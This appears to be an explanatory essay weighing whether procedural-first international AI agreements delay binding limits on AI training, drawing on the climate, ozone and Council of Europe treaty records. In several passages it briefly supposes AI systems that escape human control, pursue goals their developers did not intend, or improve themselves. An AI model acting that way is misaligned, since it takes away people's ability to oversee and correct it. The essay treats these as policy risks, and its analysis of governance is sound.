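# The objection that procedural-first AI agreements delay binding limits until it is too late

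## What a procedural-first agreement is, and the objection to it

A procedural-first agreement on artificial intelligence is an international agreement that starts with procedural duties. Governments commit to report what AI developers on their territory are doing, publish risk assessments, consult one another and meet regularly. Limits on AI development itself, such as a cap on the size of the systems companies may train, are left to a later agreement. A limits-first approach includes such limits in the negotiation from the start.

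Several proposals for an AI treaty are procedural-first, mainly because states that disagree about the dangers of AI can often still agree to talk and to disclose information. Critics reply that the later agreement on binding limits may never come, or may come too late to do any good. Governments have tried the same sequence on climate change, the ozone layer and acid rain, so the criticism can be tested against those cases.

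### Duties of process and duties of result

A procedural obligation is a duty to follow a process, whatever result it leads to. A substantive limit fixes the result, such as a cap, a cut, a ban, or a halt above some threshold. Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* describes the distinction as routine among international environmental lawyers. The International Court of Justice used it when Argentina brought a case against Uruguay over two pulp mills on a shared river. The Court treated Uruguay's duties to inform the joint river commission and to notify Argentina as procedural, separate from the question of what the mills would do to the water.

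Most AI proposals regulate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Suppose a treaty required each state to report any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP on its territory to the other states. That obligation would be procedural, and a state that reported a run of a thousand times the threshold would comply fully.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a substantive limit at the same figure, prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outright. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the race towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task). The limit would constrain developers immediately, since by their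 figures DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about four times that much compute to train.

The same draft's rule for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to classify. These runs need approval from the treaty's authorities and go ahead under monitoring. Applying for a permit is a procedure, but the permit requirement works as a limit if the authorities may refuse. A workable test is to call a rule procedural if a state could do everything it requires and still let its developers train whatever they like.

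### Binding force is a separate question

An agreement's procedures can be binding even when its limits are not, as the Paris Agreement of 2015 shows. It requires states to submit reports on their emission targets, as Lennart Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. But the emission cuts at its core are non-binding, which the policy analyst Jared Perlo (2025) criticises in *After Paris*. The earlier Kyoto Protocol made cuts legally binding for industrialised countries.

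| | Legally binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedural obligation** | Submitting a national emissions target under the Paris Agreement | A declaration in which governments promise to keep meeting about AI |
| **Substantive limit** | Emission cuts for industrialised countries under the Kyoto Protocol | A joint announcement by two governments that neither will allow training above a threshold |

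AI already has a binding treaty that limits very little. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the only binding international treaty on AI, and finds that it contains no obligation directed at general-purpose AI, the broad class of model behind today's chatbots and agents. Eight jurisdictions in the study had negotiated or signed the convention, and none took on such an obligation by doing so. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, add that the convention makes exceptions for national security, national defence and activities before deployment, which include training.

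### How treaties and framework conventions work

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates rights and duties under international law. Its title (convention, protocol, agreement, accord) normally makes no legal difference, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. But governments often call a document a "declaration" to signal that it states aspirations and creates no legal duty.

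Negotiators first adopt the treaty, which settles its text. Governments then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification commits the state to the treaty's duties, and the interval before it gives each government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The treaty enters into force once the conditions in its text are met, commonly a fixed number of ratifications. Some treaties also require particular states to ratify. An AI treaty that required both the United States and China to ratify would cover the two leading developers from the day it took effect, but either country could prevent it from taking effect.

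The time these steps take varies widely. The Council of Europe adopted its AI convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, according to a policy brief by GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank. The UN climate convention took 22 months from May 1992 to enter into force, and the 1985 ozone convention took three and a half years, based on dates from Villalobos and Maas. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for making treaties, took more than ten years. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force.

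A framework convention splits the regulation of a problem between an opening treaty and later treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas find at least three kinds of clause in the opening treaty. The first sets objectives. The second places broad commitments on the parties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies, and these are binding, though vague, as soon as the convention enters into force. The third creates institutions to keep the negotiation going, usually a conference of the parties (the "COP" of the climate talks) and a secretariat. Each protocol is a separate treaty with more specific duties, and most are open only to states that have joined the parent convention.

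A framework convention can contain limits as well as procedures from the start. Governments can write firm rules where they already agree and leave the rest for later. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, regulated the transport of waste in detail and left liability to a protocol. A procedural-first arrangement also need not be a framework convention, since it could be an agreement between two governments only to hold regular talks on AI.

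Lawyers disagree about how much time the two-step form saves. According to the UN Treaty Collection, protocols under a framework treaty allow "a more simplified and accelerated treaty-making process". Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool*, points out that both conventions and protocols fall under the ordinary law of treaties, and concludes that they are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. For limits on AI, the second view seems more accurate. States would have to adopt and ratify a protocol capping training separately, and a state could stay in the parent convention without joining the protocol. The parent convention would save the time it takes to set up a forum, and perhaps some argument over aims, but states would still face the hard bargaining over the limits themselves.

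### The objection in three premises

Stated in full, the objection rests on three premises.

1. The ceiling premise: agreements that start with process tend to stay there. Their designers intend a floor, a minimum on which later rules build, but the first step becomes a ceiling, the most that states will accept.
2. The speed premise: AI may advance faster than states can negotiate a second step and bring it into force.
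3. The deadline premise: past some point in the development of AI, limits come too late to help.

The ceiling premise concerns how governments behave inside a regime, and it would make sense even for a technology that never changed. Some who favour a framework convention take it seriously. Villalobos and Maas recommend one for AI, but warn that without strong obligations on some issues it could prove ineffective "like many framework conventions before it". The Montreal Protocol, which restricts ozone-depleting substances, is a counterexample because it followed its parent convention by two years. But the premise describes a tendency, so a single counterexample does not refute it.

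Finke contrasts the "high speed and exponential nature" of AI development with ozone depletion, which was slow and roughly linear. For the speed premise, the shape of the curve matters as much as the pace. A five-year delay adds five years' worth of harm if the harm accumulates steadily, but if the relevant quantity doubles every year, it will be 32 times larger by the end of the same delay.

The deadline premise has a stark version and a gradual one. In the stark version, developers build a system that humans cannot control, and a treaty signed afterwards makes no difference. Scher and colleagues argue that limits have to come early and err on the side of caution because nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous capabilities.

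The gradual version requires no such catastrophe, only that limits become less effective with each year of waiting. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which takes more intrusive rules. As AI chips spread, inspectors find them harder to track. Algorithms also improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for five years, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which their draft starts to require approval. They would restrict research into algorithms for this reason. On the gradual version, late limits are more burdensome and cover less, but they are still worth having.

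The ceiling premise and the timing premises are independent, so either can fail without the other. If states move steadily from reporting to binding caps over eight years, but AI passes the point of no return in four, the caps come too late even though the regime never got stuck. If AI takes forty years to become dangerous and the reporting regime never grows into anything else, states have ample time but don't use it. The two timing premises, speed and deadline, are not independent in this way, because the objection needs both. If AI advances faster than diplomacy but limits help whenever they arrive, delay is harmful but not fatal. If there is a deadline and diplomacy meets it, the limits arrive in time.

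A defender of procedural-first agreements therefore has to show both that such agreements can lead to binding limits and that those limits can arrive in time. Evidence that ozone diplomacy moved from general duties to cuts counts against the ceiling premise, but it doesn't show that AI limits would come soon enough. A forecast that superintelligence is decades away suggests there is more time, but not that a procedural regime would ever adopt limits. Likewise, critics can't treat a forecast that superintelligence is near as evidence that reporting regimes stagnate.

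### Who argues this, and against what

Most people who warn about acting too late are not discussing treaty design. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME on 23 September 2026, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". He made a fuller case earlier that month in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an opinion piece for the British broadcaster LBC. He argued that merely slowing development, as the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just suggested, would do nothing about the risk of extinction. He wants countries to ban superintelligence at home and then seek bilateral agreements, backed by credible deterrence and verified through Western leverage over chips. He does not want a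 global regulator.

This is an attack on delay and half-measures, and it does not cover whether a treaty should open with reporting duties. Miotti argues that governments can move very quickly once they understand the risk, citing the more than 70 British parliamentarians who called for a ban three days after a departing Anthropic engineer's public warning. If he is right, a second step could also come quickly after a scare, which would weaken the speed premise and help the other side. But a call from 70 legislators falls far short of a ratified treaty, so it is weak evidence for either side.

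The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, took a similar position the next day. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, its president, Anthony Aguirre (2026), welcomed that week's calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation demanded practical solutions. He asked every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make companies and their executives liable for harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities (above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves), and shut non-compliant companies out of its market. These are all national measures, and Aguirre does not say in what order a treaty should proceed. But his complaint applies indirectly to procedural-first diplomacy, because the executives who briefed the Security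 Council that week had asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents, which are mostly procedural duties.

Other warnings add dates to the deadline premise. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, urged Britain to lead the way to a pause as the AI summit met in New Delhi in February 2026. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, from November, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, thinks the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Hinton's estimate is one expert's judgement and concerns domestic legislation.

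Perlo comes much closer to the objection. Writing after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, he compared the AI summits with the climate conferences, which took 21 years to produce the Paris Agreement, a treaty he called "a meager pact". He argued that international governance does not move as fast as AI will, and that policymakers have no time to repeat that process. The comparison draws on both the ceiling premise and the speed premise. Climate history complicates the ceiling premise, because the binding Kyoto Protocol came only two years after the first climate conference. Kyoto's problems came later, when the United States did not ratify it and some countries missed their targets. Perlo's proposal is also milder than his warning suggests. He wanted the next summit to open serious discussions on binding agreements, with frameworks and draft text ready for when the risks become real. A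 supporter of a framework convention could agree to that, since Perlo is objecting to summits that never move towards binding rules.

Finke, by contrast, objects to the procedural-first sequence itself. Under the 1985 ozone convention, states that were not yet sure what to do committed to research and accepted no binding restrictions. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would reverse the order. Restrictions on training would apply from the first stage, and states would put off only the decision about when to relax them. He argues only from timing and doesn't claim that process regimes stagnate, but reversing the order would lessen that problem too. If talks on a second step deadlock, a procedural-first agreement leaves the world with no limits, while Finke's design keeps them in place at least until the agreement expires.

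Finke can reverse the order because he assumes that NATO's members and China have already agreed to sign. Without that assumption the objection is incomplete, because the delay in a procedural-first agreement is a reason to prefer limits-first only if states would accept limits sooner that way. Scher and colleagues, who hold the stark version of the deadline premise, concede that the political will for their ban does not exist, so they offer a staged path to it that begins with confidence-building and transparency measures.

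## The proposals for a framework convention on AI

Two papers from 2024 describe in some detail what a framework convention on AI could look like. One is a chapter by Villalobos and Maas, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI. The other comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Neither fits the critics' description exactly, because both raise delay as a concern and propose design features meant to avoid it.

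### A convention with protocols attached

The CIGI paper *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) gives the opening treaty the very broad aim of beneficial, safe and inclusive AI on behalf of all humanity. Under this aim, it lists three sub-objectives and nine possible protocols. Three protocols would spread the benefits of AI by widening access to AI tools, using AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and sharing productivity gains. Four would deal with risks to public safety, concentrations of power, extremely persuasive AI, and military use. The last two concern how humanity should make decisions about future AI, including AI that might be sentient.

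The convention itself would require very little of states. They would agree on objectives and principles and set up a conference of the parties. The authors suggest leaving most other institutions to the protocols so that governments can sign quickly. The limits would be in the protocol on global public safety and security risks, which the authors want states to negotiate early. This protocol would cover the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over AI, and it would sort AI systems into four tiers.

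| Assessed risk to global public safety | What the protocol would allow |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anything, unless a country chooses to regulate |
| Manageable | Development and use under licence, following common global standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until adequate safety and control methods exist |

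The two upper tiers are substantive limits. A council would set the thresholds and make the other political decisions, a scientific commission would assess the risks, and an agency would check whether states comply.

Under this scheme, states could accept the rule before they agree on how dangerous AI is. Politicians decide how much risk to tolerate, much as nuclear regulators typically require the chance of severe core damage at a plant to stay below one in 10,000 per year. Scientists then estimate how much risk a given system poses. If AI advances slowly and control methods improve, few systems will reach the upper tiers. If capabilities advance faster than control methods, even the joint laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could. The estimate is the weak point, since the authors accept that methods for assessing such risks are in their infancy. Where scientists disagree,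 the authors would have regulators use the most conservative of the reasonable estimates.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to adopt the convention and the first protocol as soon as possible, and they would let a core group of countries start the protocol before it applies to everyone. But they set no dates, so the objection applies to the time between the two agreements. If governments sign the convention within a year and then argue over the safety protocol for ten, the world will have only a set of principles and a regular conference during that decade.

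### The case for settling the details later

Defenders argue on political grounds that mild duties attract states that would refuse strict ones. Based on the trends of 2024, Villalobos and Maas thought that one or two rival treaties were feasible. The United States and its allies might agree on the safety of AI models, with obligations loose enough to protect their lead. China might gather countries of the Global South around a second treaty that emphasised sharing the benefits of AI. A framework convention could bring both groups into one regime, because vague duties on safety and benefit-sharing would give each side something it wants. Member states would then find it harder to pick their negotiating partners issue by issue, and each would know that it had a seat in later talks.

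They add that a general duty sets only a minimum, so ambitious governments can pass stricter laws at home. The conference of the parties can also refine the shared commitments over time. They think even a vague agreement is arguably better than none.

The other main argument is that nobody yet knows how capable AI systems will become or where a threshold should lie, so a treaty that sets one early may set it in the wrong place. This is one side of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so embedded that changing course is slow and expensive. Villalobos and Maas conclude that states should leave the specific rules to protocols written when more is known. Multilateral treaties are also very hard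 to amend, so a text agreed in a hurry could lock in bad law on AI for decades.

A compute threshold that nobody could revise might become too loose. With the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after three years, permit models as capable as ones that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when negotiators set it. The threshold could also become too strict if better safety methods made larger models harmless.

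This is a good reason to keep a fixed number out of a treaty's text, but a weaker reason to postpone limits. In the CIGI protocol, the council can change the thresholds and the commission keeps its risk assessments up to date, so a limit could apply from the first day and be adjusted later. Defenders can fairly reply that a government unwilling to accept a fixed cap may be even less willing to let a council lower it later. But that is a problem of political will, which waiting for better science would not solve.

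The Collingridge dilemma supports arguments for early limits as well as for delay, because its second half, that control gets harder with time, is close to the gradual version of the deadline premise. Villalobos and Maas treat ignorance about AI as a reason to delay detailed rules on contested questions, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues think that the same ignorance may require states to act before they fully understand the risks. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also observe that commitments to share AI's profits are easier to make, and more likely to hold, before the profits exist. The same is plausibly true of limits, because a government gives up less by forgoing a system that nobody can build yet than by banning one that its companies already sell.

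One version of the uncertainty argument survives this. If a crisis comes suddenly, governments without any shared institutions may improvise badly, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that measures designed and tested in advance would reduce that danger. A procedural convention would at least give governments a forum and some common information. Whether they would have time to use it depends on how much warning they get.

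### The convention that already exists

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced a framework convention on AI, so the claim that mild duties attract more states can be compared with a real case. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius and aims to keep activities throughout the life of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

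The convention imposes broad duties. Article 16 requires states to have a framework for managing the risks and impacts of AI, and to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses. A state that considered a ban and decided against it would have complied with the duty to assess. Villalobos and Maas find that the convention's obligations mostly repeat what international rules already require.

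The convention covers public authorities directly, but each state can choose whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or address the risks from their activities by other means. Governments have chosen differently, according to the declarations published in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the obligations to private actors. The EU will do so through its own AI Act, for companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. Ukraine promises only "other appropriate measures".

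Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty. *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, is more critical and calls the provision on companies a "get-out clause". Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity and for national security to limit the convention's effect. These gaps matter a great deal to critics of procedural-first agreements, because private companies build most of the leading models and governments would probably class their most dangerous uses as national security.

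Even this undemanding treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan (Overheid.nl). Fifteen of the signatories were Council of Europe member states, but none of them had ratified it. Only the EU had, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

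That is slow, though not unusually so. The convention had gone 29 months since its adoption without entering into force, longer than the climate convention took but shorter than the ozone convention. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for supporting it as soon as they sign, which helps explain the delay.

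Portfolio suggests two possible reasons why they then hesitate: the routine work of getting a treaty approved at home, and the prospect that entry into force would start the work of the conference of the parties. The conference would interpret the convention, monitor how states carry it out and gradually develop common expectations, though it could not punish anyone. If that prospect does put governments off, it is a problem for the defenders, who rely on this body to make vague duties more specific. However, this explanation is one article's interpretation, and no government in the article gives it as a reason.

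China has not signed the Council of Europe's AI convention either, despite its mild terms. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* reports one explanation, that China wants to help write the global rules and keeps its distance from efforts led by the West. The 2001 Budapest Convention on cybercrime, an older Council of Europe treaty, met similar resistance. Brazil stayed out until 2022 and India had still not signed when Villalobos and Maas wrote, partly because neither had taken part in the negotiations. Villalobos and Maas would therefore make their AI convention a separate treaty, negotiated among all states. The Council of Europe's experience suggests that participation can depend as much on who writes a treaty as on how little the treaty requires, though it does not refute their claim about participation.

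### Commitments that each country sets for itself

Other proposals would copy the Paris Agreement on climate change, under which each country chooses its own target. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* argues that a binding global treaty may be unworkable because countries differ too much in their interests and technical capacity. It interprets earlier research as showing that imposing goals on states does not widen participation and that giving them complete freedom does not produce results. It therefore proposes combining voluntary commitments with shared global goals and peer accountability, in which governments answer to one another for their promises. States would introduce the scheme in phases and tailor it to different domains of AI, and developing countries would receive technical assistance.

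Advocates of national commitments usually cite the Kyoto Protocol as evidence. Its members negotiated binding targets collectively, and according to Harvard International Review, this strictness probably discouraged some large polluters, including the United States. The Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own commitments, has more than 190 parties. A similar agreement on AI might have each government announce which models it will test before release, or how large a training run may be before the developer needs a licence. Others would then press it to do more. Such a scheme could start quickly because governments would not have to agree on a common cap.

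The same article acknowledges that governments can pledge too little, or more than they can deliver, and that those that miss their own targets have a reason not to criticise others. The main hope it ends with is that a wide agreement would symbolise the possibility of diplomacy. It also notes that most experts who compare AI with climate change prefer a scientific monitoring body to a treaty.

The comparison with climate is even weaker for the most extreme risks. Each tonne of carbon a country avoids emitting helps a little, whatever other countries do. But if a single uncontrollable AI system could cause a global catastrophe, one country that allowed it could undo everyone else's restraint. Wide membership also matters less when a few countries host the leading developers. A pledge system with 190 members would restrain very little if the United States and China promised almost nothing.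 The Harvard article itself suggests that both may be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate. National pledges look more useful against harms that fall mostly inside the country that makes the rules, such as biased software in its courts or hospitals.

A Paris-style agreement also has no scheduled second step at which states would negotiate common limits. It depends on governments strengthening their own pledges, so the ceiling premise would apply to those pledges.

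### Whether a timetable solves the problem

Villalobos and Maas accept much of the objection. They expect some governments to treat a minimum duty as the most they have to do, and they say that AI's dangers may be more immediate or harder to repair than those of climate change. They also acknowledge that states might ratify the convention but refuse its protocols, and that a vague convention might create the illusion that the world had regulated AI and crowd out better solutions. This last risk qualifies their claim that a vague agreement is better than none, because the claim would not hold if the vague agreement displaced a stronger one.

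They also document how slow protocols can be. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention did. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the gap was ten years for the Cartagena Protocol and 21 for the Nagoya Protocol. For the Montreal Protocol on ozone, it was only four months.

As a remedy, Villalobos and Maas propose that the convention list the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps within set periods. The list would stay open so that states could add protocols for unforeseen problems. Villalobos and Maas think a concrete agenda from the start would make it more plausible that meaningful protocols would follow with less delay.

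A duty to negotiate by a certain date would help somewhat, because opponents could no longer keep a subject off the agenda and a missed date would be embarrassing. But such a duty is itself procedural, since a state could attend every session, reject every draft and still comply. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its parties since 1970 to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and towards disarmament, and the nuclear powers still have their arsenals. That treaty set no fixed date, so a firm deadline might do better, but a date alone does not give a reluctant government a reason to agree.

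A negotiating timetable also leaves out ratification, which can take longer than the talks. Negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and it entered into force more than seven years later. An AI convention might require a safety protocol within two years, and negotiators might meet that deadline. If ratification then took only as long as the Council of Europe's convention has already been pending, the limits would start almost four and a half years after the talks opened. Bringing the parent convention into force could add to that time.

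Villalobos and Maas have another idea that would save more time. The convention could set up basic systems for implementation and verification, which the conference of the parties would then develop without a separate protocol. This would avoid a second round of ratification, but governments would have to give the conference real power in advance, which they may resist for the reason Portfolio suggests.

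A timetable answers the objection if states broadly want limits but are slow to start talking. If they disagree about whether to limit AI at all, it still relies on them agreeing later. A timetable would have more force if missing the date had a consequence, such as a default limit taking effect, as in the proposals for agreed triggers.

The rest of the remedy does more to prevent delay, but it gives up part of the procedural-first sequence. Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid convention, with vague duties on contested questions and detailed obligations wherever states already agree. Those obligations could include red lines against highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or could very easily be misused. An international institution would immediately begin verifying compliance. Countries that ignored the rules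 could lose access to other members' markets or to some of AI's benefits, much as the nuclear non-proliferation regime makes access to technology depend on membership.

Finke, who wants restrictions from the first stage, would have little objection to this hybrid if its red lines were strict enough. It is unclear whether states agree on them. Villalobos and Maas point to UN General Assembly resolutions that endorse "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, and to a growing view among governments and experts that states should strictly prohibit certain types or uses of AI. But a government can vote for trustworthy AI while its companies try to build systems that a red line would forbid. If states do agree on the red lines, they can write them into the first treaty without waiting for a protocol. Otherwise they will drop the limits during negotiation, leaving the procedural convention that the critics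 object to.

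## The climate treaties since 1992

The UN climate talks are the obvious precedent for the ceiling premise, and the one Perlo chose. Governments adopted the framework convention in 1992, and five years later, in the Kyoto Protocol, they agreed on legally binding emission caps for rich countries. The caps later lapsed, and the Paris Agreement, which replaced them, went back to mostly procedural duties. In the common account, which leaves out Kyoto, governments began in 1992 with reporting duties and vague aims, and have been meeting and reporting ever since while emissions rise.

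| Treaty | Adopted | In force | Main procedural obligations | Main duties about emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | May 1992 | March 1994 | Count and report emissions (Articles 4(1) and 12) | Industrialised countries adopt policies, aiming to return to 1990 levels (Article 4(2)) |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | Yearly inventories and expert review (Articles 5, 7 and 8) | Caps on industrialised countries for 2008–2012 (Article 3(1) and Annex B) |
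| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | A new national target every five years, and progress reports (Articles 4(2), 4(9) and 13) | Each country pursues measures aimed at meeting its own target (Article 4(2)) |

### From a general aim to binding caps

The 1992 convention placed only slightly heavier obligations on industrialised countries than on others. Article 4(2) required them to adopt policies on emissions and to report on these "with the aim" of returning to 1990 levels. This was only an aim because American negotiators had refused a binding target.

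However, Article 4(2)(d) also required the first conference of the parties to review whether these commitments were adequate. In Berlin in 1995, the parties concluded that the commitments were inadequate and set a 1997 deadline to agree on something stronger, which they met. This is the best evidence for the timetable that Villalobos and Maas propose for AI, because a scheduled review and a negotiating deadline, both procedural, led to substantive limits. It helped that European governments had wanted binding targets since before 1992, so they needed only an opportunity to negotiate them, which the review provided.

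Article 3(1) of the Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to keep their emissions within fixed amounts from 2008 to 2012, with the aim of cutting their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels. Annex B set cuts of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan, while Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level and Iceland could emit 10% more. A country that exceeded its cap could buy unused allowances from another or pay for projects that cut emissions abroad. If it was still over the cap, it had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%.

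Kyoto is therefore a counterexample to the ceiling premise, but its dates support the speed premise. The first capped year began almost 16 years after governments adopted the framework convention. Negotiating the caps took less than three of those years. Ratification took more than seven, because Article 25 kept the protocol from taking effect until industrialised countries that produced 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States dropped out, the protocol could not reach that share without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004.

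### Why the caps did not last

The United States was the first large country to reject the protocol. In July 1997, months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that capped rich countries' emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

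The Senate objected to what governments had agreed in Berlin, that the new talks would add no commitments for developing countries. Governments had a good reason for this, since rich countries had caused most of the warming up to then. But China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in the mid-2000s, before the caps took effect. The caps covered a shrinking share of emissions, which made it harder for the countries that had accepted them to justify the cost at home.

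A second period of caps was supposed to start in 2013. Canada, which was far above its limit, gave notice in 2011 that it would leave. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol but refused new targets. The remaining countries agreed in Doha in 2012 to cuts through 2020, but the amendment that made these cuts binding entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. Governments set no later targets under the protocol, although the International Court of Justice has since confirmed that it keeps some legal effect, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes in *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*.

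The penalty for exceeding a cap had the same weakness. It was a deduction from the country's allowance for the next period, so a country could avoid it by refusing to take part in that period. The ozone treaty, by contrast, tightened its limits over time and brought in developing countries.

For an AI treaty, this adds a problem that the ceiling premise does not cover. A framework convention on AI might produce a protocol that caps training, but the cap might expire a few years later because the next round of talks failed. A limit with no end date would avoid this, and so would one that stays in place until states agree to relax it, as Finke proposes.

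### Whether Kyoto changed what countries did

Igor Shishlov and two colleagues checked the final accounts of the protocol's first period in the journal *Climate Policy* in 2016 and found that all 36 countries that took part fully had complied. Nine of them had emitted more than their caps and covered the excess by buying units from elsewhere, which the protocol allowed.

Compliance is weak evidence that Kyoto had an effect, though, because some caps were very easy to meet. Industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed after 1990, and emissions fell with it, so Russia and its neighbours received far more allowances than they needed. Shishlov and his colleagues found that the group as a whole beat its target by about 2.4 billion tonnes a year, and estimated that these surplus allowances, known as "hot air", came to 2.2 billion. For Russia, Kyoto had almost no "depth", the term political scientists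 use for how far an agreement makes states act differently.

Other countries seem to have done more. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that a Kyoto commitment lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7%, but they found no change in its carbon footprint, which also counts emissions from making the goods it imports. Some of the emissions had apparently moved to countries without caps.

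AI developers could respond in the same way. If a treaty capped training in only some countries, companies could train models elsewhere and sell access to them across the border. Moving a training run is probably easier than moving a steelworks, at least where data centres already exist.

### Copenhagen and the return to procedure

Governments had planned to agree on a successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen in December 2009. The talks broke down, and in the final hours the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord. Several other countries objected, so the conference only "took note" of it. The accord had no legal force, but it invited each country to write its own target or actions into an appendix, and the Paris Agreement later used the same method.

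Article 4(2) of the Paris Agreement requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive national targets, called nationally determined contributions or NDCs, and to pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving them. No article requires a country to meet its targets. Article 4(9) requires a new target every five years, and under Article 4(3) each one will go beyond the last. Article 13 obliges countries to report on their progress and submit to expert review. Article 14 has all parties take stock of their collective progress every five years, and Article 15 sets up a compliance committee that has no power to punish.

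Negotiators designed the agreement this way partly because the United States had never ratified Kyoto. A treaty with binding targets would have needed the Senate's consent, so the American delegation could not accept one. In the last hours of the conference, the delegation found that the draft of Article 4(4) said rich countries "shall" make economy-wide cuts. The French hosts changed the word to "should", and President Obama could then join without a Senate vote.

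The Paris Agreement entered into force less than eleven months after its adoption, which supports the defenders' claim that states join quickly when the duties are mild. But the Council of Europe's AI convention also imposes mild duties, and it had still not entered into force 29 months after its adoption. Governments probably wanted the Paris Agreement more. The American and Chinese presidents had announced their emissions targets together before the Paris conference, and both then pressed for early ratification.

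The climate regime moved from procedure to limits and back again. A critic could still fairly argue from this record that procedure is the most that nearly all states will accept for long. But this claim differs from the ceiling premise, because it is no reason to think that starting with limits would have worked better. The US Senate opposed a cap by 95 votes to none in 1997 and is unlikely to have accepted one in 1992.

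### Emissions and projected warming

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly Emissions Gap Report compares what countries have promised with what is needed to meet the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. According to the October 2026 edition, the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports from the same edition that emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015, and by 0.8% a year since 2016. At those rates, the world now emits at least 50% more than it did when the talks began.

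This trend alone doesn't show that the climate treaties failed, because that depends on what would have happened without them. Emissions could have doubled, or they could have followed the same path, since much of the change has had other causes. China's industrial boom drove a large part of the growth after 2000, and no treaty duty applied to it. The slowdown since 2016 coincides with the Paris Agreement, but also with a steep fall in the price of solar panels.

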